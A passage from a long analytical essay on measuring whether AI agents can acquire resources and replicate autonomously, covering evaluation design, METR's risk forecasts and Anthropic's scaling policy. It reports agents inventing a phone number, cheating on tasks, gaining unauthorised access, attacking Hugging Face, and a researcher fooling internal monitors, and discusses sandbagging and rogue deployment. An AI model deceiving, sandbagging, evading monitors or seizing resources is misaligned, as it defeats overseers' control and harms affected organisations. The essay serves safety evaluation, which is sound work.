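Matched tasks show where an agent's skill fails, but they don't show how the agent gained that skill. To find out whether research training improves resource acquisition, evaluators can train a copy of a model further on research tasks only, then test both the original and the copy on resource acquisition.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's success rate on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points. The trained model kept better track of its goals, and the share of runs in which it ran a formal test of its code nearly doubled.

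This is evidence of transfer between quite different kinds of work. But a program scored every office task, and SWE-Bench Pro also uses automatic tests, so the experiment only shows transfer from one kind of checkable work to another. Ritchie and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, hypothesize that the length and structure of the tasks caused the improvement. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with gains on five outside tests, but attributes some of them to training that explicitly encouraged the model to make an effort. Those gains may not show that skill transferred, because a model that learns not to give up early will improve at almost everything.

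Technical training can also improve performance on business tasks. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a model trained on long command-line tasks improved on all twelve benchmarks, including tests of customer service and office automation. However, the model doesn't have to find the customers or the work in those tests.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found much less transfer. They trained two small models in one of five simple environments, including a web shop, a search task and a household game, then tested them in all five. Success in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points, while average success in the other four changed by between −3 and +7 points. On average, the gain elsewhere was about 7% of the gain in the training environment. Some training reduced success elsewhere, as when the larger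 model's success rate in the web shop fell from 29% to 10% after training in a simple grid world.

The difference may come from the size of the models or the variety of their training. Xi and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in a single environment each, while the office tasks covered 27 categories. They also found that training across several environments gave better overall results. A six-month research project is varied too, so the small-model result probably underestimates the transfer from research training, but it is a good reason to measure that transfer instead of assuming it.

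An experiment on resource acquisition would need a control group, which the following proposal includes. Evaluators would train one copy of a model on research tasks and another for the same amount of time on short, unrelated tasks. The second copy would show how much a model improves just from more training. The share of the research gain that carries over is:

transfer = (A₁ − A₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

A₁ and R₁ are the research-trained copy's gains in resource acquisition and research, and A₀ and R₀ are the control copy's gains. Suppose the research-trained copy improves by 20 points on research and 6 points on resource acquisition, while the control copy improves by 4 points on each. The transfer would appear to be 6/20, or 30%, without the control, but subtracting the control copy's gains reduces it to (6 − 4)/(20 − 4), or 12.5%.

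The experiment should include two kinds of research training, one that a computer scores and one that experts judge. If only the second improves performance on tasks with slow feedback, research skill alone isn't enough, and the content of the training matters. Each kind should have several training runs, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

A small model may be so bad at acquiring resources that it scores zero both before and after training, which would hide any transfer. The experiment therefore needs some easy tasks or a strong model, and only developers can train the strongest models. Training a model on research creates little new danger, since developers already do it. Training a copy directly to acquire resources would be a useful comparison, but it would create the ability that worries evaluators, so they should do it only with weak models in a simulation.

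### From a simulation to a live trial

Evaluators could run these tests in three settings, which become more realistic and more dangerous. This sequence is also a proposal.

| Setting | What it can show | What it misses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated economy | The effect of each feature, over hundreds of runs | How real customers and institutions respond | The agent reaches outside systems through a flaw in the test |
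| Sealed copy of real services | Whether the agent can use real software and respond to people who play customers, bank staff or investigators | Real demand and unexpected events | The same, with more complex software to secure |
| Live trial with capped funds and consent | Whether strangers pay and institutions accept the agent | Average performance, because runs are few and slow | Harm to people outside the trial |

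In a live trial, a bank or payment company should enforce the spending limit, since an agent may ignore a limit in its instructions. The platforms should agree to the trial in advance, and customers should know that they are dealing with an AI. Telling customers makes the trial somewhat less realistic, because people who know it is a test may be more patient or more mischievous. A bank could make its part more realistic by letting the agent apply for an account and not warning the staff who review applications.

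The live trial would be what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call an *open-world evaluation* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. These evaluations use a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and people study the records of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

In their own example, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had forgotten where to find its login details.

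The records contained information that a score would have missed. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent reorganised its checks without being told to and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. An agent that pays its own bills would need to be able to cut its costs like this, and a benchmark that ends when the app is ready wouldn't test that ability.

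According to Kapoor and colleagues, such tests can reveal what agents can do at their best and give early warning of abilities that may soon become common. But other researchers can't repeat the tests exactly, and a few runs aren't enough to rank models or estimate how often an agent would succeed. The internet also changes, so a newer agent may find information online that an older one couldn't.

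Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people help with obstacles that are incidental to the ability being tested, such as the puzzles that websites use to block bots, but identity and security checks are a central part of acquiring resources. An agent that needs a person to pass them has not acquired resources on its own. Evaluators could still help it continue, provided they record a failure at that step. In the App Store trial, people supplied the developer account and helped with security checks that Apple reserves for humans, which was reasonable for a test of publishing an app.

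### What could make the results misleading

Weak elicitation could make it look as if research skill doesn't transfer when it does. Developers have spent years improving scaffolds, the software around a model, for coding agents, but have done much less for agents that sell things. The scaffold can matter a lot. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold, but estimated less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Evaluators should therefore put equal effort into elicitation for every version of a task and check whether a larger token budget helps. METR gave the same model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

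Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent this, partly because capable models are likely to work it out anyway. They argue that success shows the ability whether or not the agent knew. They are right, but failure is harder to interpret because knowing about the test can lower performance. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a vending simulation and did worse because it treated ordinary events as traps.

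A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. A model that did its best at research but hid its ability to acquire resources would produce the same scores as a model whose research skill didn't transfer. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning, but it described this evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's assurances, which it had not verified, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Evaluators could check for sandbagging by briefly training a copy of the model on a few resource-acquisition tasks. If the copy's score jumps, the model probably had the ability already.

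Cheating affects the results in the opposite direction. METR's estimate for the same model would have risen to 3 hours and 50 minutes if METR had counted cheating as success. In a test of resource acquisition, cheating is also hard to define. An agent that steals a simulated customer's password has broken the rules but also shown an ability the test is meant to detect. Evaluators should record honest income, theft within the simulation and tampering with the test separately, and treat only tampering as making the result invalid.

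A live trial is better at showing that an agent can acquire resources than at showing that it can't, because an agent that fails a few runs in a row may still succeed fairly often. By the same calculation as for METR's four money-making runs, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 20 failures with up to 14%. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, which would cost about $59,000 at the price of the App Store trial.

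Finally, a test can affect people who never agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Claude models all began in evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues report that less capable agents in AI Village, a long-running public experiment, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. They recommend using a second AI system to watch the agent, since people had checked their own agent every day and still noticed the invented phone number only later. Daily checks would also have been too slow for the July incident, which grew within hours.

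A sealed copy should have no connection to the internet, and any passwords inside it should be useless elsewhere. Evaluators should try to break out of it before they put a capable agent inside. If they can't make it secure, they should test a weaker model or use a simpler simulation.

### Testing inclination separately

In all of these tests, someone tells the agent to obtain resources or gives it a task that requires them, so the tests measure whether the agent can acquire resources, not whether it is inclined to. Methods that improve a test of ability can spoil a test of inclination. For example, Kinniment and colleagues overrode refusals, which would count as results in a test of inclination.

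A separate test could give the agent an ordinary research task without mentioning acquiring resources. Extra resources would be within reach, such as an idle GPU account belonging to another team. In half of the runs, the agent would have enough computing power to complete the task, and in the other half it would need more. The instructions would explicitly forbid using other accounts in only some of the runs.

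Unlike the runs in the July incident, the session should continue after the agent finishes its task, so that evaluators can see whether the agent keeps access it no longer needs.

Leaving out the instruction doesn't always remove the goal. Zhang and Shang deleted the sentence telling their agents to survive, but the agents gave struggling companions about as much energy as before, since running out of energy still ended an agent's participation. Even in the economies where energy had no such effect, agents kept competing for access to paid work. They may have been inclined to seek resources, or they may just have been using the elections and tasks that the simulation offered.

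An agent recognising the test is a much bigger problem here than in a test of ability, as Kapoor and colleagues also note, because the agent may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Evaluators can't tell the agent it is being tested, and they may not be able to hide the test. Records of ordinary work inside AI companies would partly avoid this problem, but evaluators can't control what resources were available or whether the agent needed them.

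Detecting rare behaviour also requires many runs. If an agent takes resources in one run out of 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that gives the same agent a million similar tasks should expect it to happen about 1,000 times.

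## What may a risk assessment infer from research ability?

Until someone runs tests like these, an assessor has to judge a model's ability to acquire resources largely from its scores on software and research tasks. METR did this in November 2025, when it concluded that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to be capable of rogue replication within the next six months. The conclusion seems to have been right, but the main reason for it no longer applies because models have since become more capable.

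### METR's argument in November 2025

METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its successors on four premises:

1. The model was on trend. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.
2. If the trend continued, no OpenAI model would have a horizon above 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.
3. Agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, so a benchmark score is a rough upper limit on what they can do in practice.
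4. Rogue replication requires more ability than an agent at that limit would have.

To calculate the limit cautiously, METR resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of growth rate and starting horizon, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house 60 days earlier. For each future date, it took a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. The April figure is about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other extrapolations from the same data would give less than 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too low for rogue replication.

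This argument treats long-task ability as necessary for rogue replication, not as sufficient, so it can't be used to judge whether a model above the limit could replicate in this way.

METR attached several conditions. It excluded sudden breaks in the trend, such as an algorithmic breakthrough might cause, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them. It had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR reports changing no conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

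### How the premises held up in 2026

The forecast for OpenAI's models held under METR's usual scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, two months after the date of the limit. Discarding Sol's attempts to cheat raises the horizon to 71 hours, more than five times the limit. The scoring rule mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting its cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks raised its horizon only to about 5 hours and 15 minutes.

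Another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was already beyond the limit, at 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been just below it in February, at about 12 hours. METR never claimed that its limit applied to Anthropic, but a reader who took it as reassurance about AI in general would have been wrong within months.

METR's later work suggests why Anthropic's models improved so fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR had excluded this kind of break in the trend, which began at Anthropic at about the time METR was making its forecast for OpenAI.

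A change like this greatly affects an extrapolation. METR's calculation covered about seven months, including the 60-day allowance. Over that period, a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes grows to about 9 hours if it doubles every four months, but to about 30 hours, well above METR's 20-hour ceiling, if it doubles every two. An index and a time horizon may not speed up by the same factor, but a faster trend could have invalidated the argument before the six months were over. If AI is driving most of the speed-up, as METR suspects, later forecasts will face the same problem.

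METR's tests were also limited in what they could detect. A hypothetical agent that METR constructed by taking the best result any agent had achieved on each task had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR considered meaningfully higher scores achievable, but the tests had little room to distinguish a model at 13 hours from one at 25.

### Benchmarks as an upper limit

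In support of the premise about messy settings, METR cited its own study from early 2025, which found little or no productivity gain when experienced open-source developers used AI. It also used this premise to argue that a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers was unlikely. METR reasoned that people must review and correct an agent's code, and that in some areas this takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it. If people still spend a fraction r of the original time on each piece of work, the greatest possible speed-up is:

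speed-up = 1/r

At r = 0.1, the speed-up can't exceed a factor of ten, however fast the agent is. A larger speed-up would require agents that work with hardly any review, and METR's results suggested that agents weren't reliable enough for that.

A year later, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This exceeds METR's threshold if taken literally, but the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the measured pace of progress had only about doubled. People may overestimate their own gains, and writing code faster doesn't help much if a project is waiting for an experiment to finish.

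Even a doubling is a large change from METR's earlier finding of little or no gain. Over the same period, the business trials produced almost no evidence that an agent could support itself. METR had used one measure to judge both threats, but by late 2026 AI-accelerated research was much closer than self-supporting agents. An assessor can't use faster research inside a company to measure progress towards independence, especially when people direct the research and pay for the computers.

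There is still good evidence that agents do worse in messy settings when they try to find customers or run a business. The evidence is much weaker for breaking into networks, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real systems. Those agents worked as a group, so a benchmark score for one agent is not a safe upper limit on what many agents can do together.

### How much ability does independence require?

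The premise that rogue replication needs more ability than the limit is the hardest to test, because METR never said what time horizon replication would require. It argued only that evading investigators would take much greater reliability. A simple calculation shows why that claim is plausible and what it depends on.

Suppose independence requires an agent to complete five jobs in a row, each of which would take a person 20 hours. The table uses the success curve from the earlier Mythos Preview example and assumes that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the odds of any other.

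| 50% horizon | Completes one job | Completes all five, one try each | Completes all five, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours 25 minutes | 40% | 1% | 30% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 3% | 51% |
| 40 hours | 67% | 13% | 83% |

An agent at METR's limit would almost always fail if every mistake ended the operation, but it would succeed nearly a third of the time if it could try each job three times. METR's premise therefore depends on its assumption that mistakes have serious consequences when an agent faces opponents. That assumption is reasonable for fraud investigators, who may follow up a failed attempt, but less so for a rental company that accepts customers without checking who they are.

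The 40-hour row roughly matches the reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra. With only one try at each job, an agent with a 40-hour horizon is still unlikely to complete all five, but its chance is 13 times that of an agent at METR's limit. To repeat METR's argument today, an assessor would first have to show that rogue replication requires a horizon well above 40 hours.

The conclusion about sustained independence may still be correct for other reasons. Agents earned little in the business trials, and no agent is publicly known to have covered its own costs for months. This evidence is more direct than a time horizon because it comes from attempts to earn money. But a few short trials can support only a judgment that independence was unlikely for the models tested, which is a weaker claim than an upper limit on their abilities.

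METR's argument does not cover a one-time seizure of resources. Rogue replication requires an agent to keep its resources and evade shutdown, and an agent that uses a stolen server for an hour has acquired a resource without doing either. METR also explicitly excluded sabotage inside AI companies, and noted that AI might contribute to a takeover without either research automation or rogue replication.

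An assessor who took METR's conclusion that "rogue replication is very unlikely" to mean that these models would not take resources would have been unprepared for two later incidents. In April 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. This was within the six months METR's forecast covered, though the forecast was about OpenAI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, about two months after that period ended. Neither incident contradicts METR's conclusion, since none of these agents could support itself.

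### Agents that already work inside a company

METR's next assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined a question much closer to these incidents: whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The report was the first result of METR's plan, announced in late 2025, to assess whole companies periodically instead of concentrating on single models (METR, 2025).

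METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It found that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

This conclusion is compatible with METR's earlier one, even though it may sound far more alarming. A company already supplies the agents inside it with most of what an independent agent has to find.

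| What the agent needs | Outside a company | Inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Income | It has to earn or steal enough to cover its costs | The company pays the bills |
| Computing power | It has to rent or take over machines | It already runs on the company's machines |
| Accounts and identity | It has to satisfy banks and providers | It has login details for its work, and may find others |
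| A model to run | It needs a copy of the weights or paid access | The company already runs the model |
| Continued operation | It has to survive bankruptcy, closed accounts and investigators | It has to avoid or outlast the company's own monitoring |

In the earlier example, an agent needed five things, each with a 95% chance of lasting through a month, and had less than a 5% chance of keeping all five for a year. If the company supplies the first four and only continued operation is at risk, the chance of lasting the year rises to 54%. The actual figure could be much lower, because the company controls the building and, if it finds the rogue deployment, can examine the records and switch off the machines.

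Research ability is also more useful to an agent inside a laboratory than outside one. An agent that does machine-learning research knows how to start jobs on a cluster, move model weights and read the code that manages both. Any unauthorized activity would look much like its assigned work. Outside, the agent would also have to find customers and meet banks' requirements, which are not part of machine-learning research. If an agent has broad access and little supervision, strong research ability is therefore better evidence of risk inside a laboratory than of an ability to support itself outside one.

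The AI would still lack stealth. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving model and tried to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that evading monitors would be very hard for current models, because the most advanced ones relied on written reasoning for difficult tasks and a company can monitor that reasoning.

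This safeguard depends on how models reason, and a finding from early 2026 may not apply to later models. METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. In July, agents attacked OpenAI's network for days before the company's monitoring raised an alert, which shows that a company may not start searching for several days. The incident doesn't establish whether the agents could have escaped a determined search, because they weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

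METR's findings about the four companies also have limits. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas OpenAI did have that right over the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

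METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second assessment yet. Its November study covers only Anthropic and is about how fast that company's models are improving. The most thorough public assessment of rogue deployments therefore predates the July attack and the strongest current models.

### From replication to research in Anthropic's policy

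Developers have to decide in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's policy originally had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, but now has one for research automation and none for replication.

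The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the first step. Under the original policy, a model capable of ARA would have triggered a higher standard of safeguards, ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced the threshold to a checkpoint, which called only for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but it had since come to believe that ARA at the levels it first considered did not require ASL-3.

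The same update added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic's reason was that such a model could cause rapid and unpredictable progress, and the company might not be able to evaluate the risks fast enough. The ability to advance AI development might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do this, Anthropic considered that sufficient to rule out both of its thresholds for AI research. The checkpoint also gave early warning of a second danger, because Anthropic saw it as a step towards systems that might earn their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations that are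 hard to shut down.

A checkpoint like this is informative only while models fail it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon was in the two-to-eight-hour range in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was above it three months later. A 50% horizon isn't the same measure as the checkpoint, but assessors could no longer rely on models failing such tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the next threshold in its policy at the time. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

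Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month, and the current version does not include the checkpoint. The changelog gives no specific reason for removing it. The policy now has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings.

The threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals autonomously. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside major AI companies. This fits METR's finding that agents could more plausibly start a rogue deployment inside those companies than survive outside them. But an agent that ran on rented servers might not meet the threshold, because nobody would rely on it or give it sensitive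 access.

A model can meet the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the change, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

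Whether Anthropic has already met the second condition is disputed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold, based on METR's November study and the policy's wording. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its confidence interval extends above two. In November an Anthropic co-founder promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

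METR has twice criticised how Anthropic assesses this risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR later found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

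Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, a risk assessment can infer little from that about autonomous replication. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. A company could double its pace this way even if its agents, working on their own, would run out of money within a week.

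A moderately capable open-weight model could also keep itself running on stolen computing power without being able to accelerate research at a leading laboratory. A policy that measures only research automation would probably miss it. Anthropic demoted ARA because the levels it first considered did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. That reason leaves open what a more robust form would require. Keeping a separate test for replication would make sense, even if passing it triggered only an investigation.

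### The costs of being wrong

An assessor who wrongly treats research ability as proof that a model can support itself will call for unnecessary precautions. A company might delay a useful model or spend money guarding against threats that its model doesn't pose. If outside observers see several false alarms, they may ignore a real one. Anthropic's policy warns that when one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may determine how fast the field moves. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, but the harm from a false alarm still depends partly on what competitors do.

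Many of the precautions would be useful even if the assessor was wrong about resource acquisition. A model that can complete a six-month research project is valuable to thieves and may speed up AI development, so its developer has good reasons to protect the weights, restrict the model's access and keep records of its work. A false alarm is wasteful mainly when it leads to measures that only make sense for a model that can keep itself running without its developer, such as an international search for rogue copies.

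The opposite mistake, treating a lack of research ability as proof of safety, can be harder to correct than an unnecessary restriction, which a company can relax after further tests. A company that wrongly clears a model might release its weights, and it can't recall every downloaded copy. It might also give agents broad access inside its own systems. The severity of the harm is uncertain, because a population of rogue agents might stay small or die out.

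If M is the cost of wrongly clearing a model, F is the cost of an unnecessary restriction and p is the probability that the model can support itself, then restricting it has the lower expected cost when:

p > F/(F + M)

If clearing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, restriction is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 5%. The ratio is an example, and people who expect rogue agents to remain marginal would choose a smaller one. Whatever the ratio, the assessor doesn't need proof that a model can support itself before restricting it.

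How much a research test changes p depends on how often it would be passed by models that can support themselves and by models that can't. Suppose an assessor starts with p = 5% and expects 60% of models that can't support themselves to pass. The table shows p after a pass and after a fail, for two assumed pass rates among models that can support themselves.

| Share of self-supporting models that would pass | After a pass | After a failure |
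|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

If nearly every model that can support itself has the research skill, then failing a test of that skill reduces the probability that a model can support itself to about a seventh of its starting value. If three in ten self-supporting models lack the skill, perhaps because they get money through routine fraud or get help from a person, failing reduces the probability only slightly. Passing has little effect in either case, since many models that cannot support themselves would also pass.

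An agent could hardly acquire resources on its own without basic engineering skill, so failure at basic engineering is much more reassuring than failure to complete a six-month research project. The strongest models now have that skill, so this reassurance applies only to weaker ones.

### From test results to conclusions

For current models, it is better to assess sustained independence, theft of resources and rogue deployment separately, using research ability as one piece of evidence about each. The table applies to a model with the same tools and instructions it had in the test.

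| Test result | What an assessor may infer | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes week-long software tasks with automatic scoring | It can do much of the technical work of running a model on its own servers. This doesn't show that it could pay for them | Trials that count the cost of running the model and last for months |
| The agent fails basic software tasks despite good elicitation | It is unlikely to run its own operation without help | Tests with better tools, other copies and a human partner |
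| The agent fails a six-month research project | Its research has limits. This isn't evidence that it couldn't live on routine work, fraud or theft | Direct tests of earning money and gaining access |
| The agent completes a six-month, open-ended project that experts accept | It can plan, recover from errors and judge its own work over months. Independence becomes more likely, though still unproven | Matched tasks with delayed feedback, an opponent and mistakes that are final |
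| The agent copies a model onto a prepared machine | It can carry out self-replication in the narrow sense | Evidence that it can find and pay for machines or steal them, and how long the copies last |
| The agent takes over a well-protected test network | It may be able to seize computing power from owners who aren't watching closely | Tests against human defenders that continue after the break-in |
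| The agent earns nothing in a few short business trials | It doesn't reliably earn a quick, honest income. Occasional success is still possible | More runs, longer trials and simulations in which fraud is possible |
| The agent takes resources without permission | It is capable of this kind of seizure and sometimes inclined to it. Its developer needs better containment now, whatever its time horizon | How often it happens in ordinary use, and whether the agent keeps access it no longer needs |
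| The agent takes nothing in 3,000 runs | The rate is probably below one in 1,000 under the same conditions | Records from real work, with harder tasks and resources within reach |
| A company's research speeds up because of AI | AI is helping with research. This doesn't show that agents can work without people or support themselves | The share of work agents complete without people, and separate tests of independence |
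| Agents inside a company could start a small rogue deployment | The company needs monitoring and tight access controls, even if the agents could not survive outside | Attempts by testers to hide a deployment, and drills that measure how fast the company finds and stops it |
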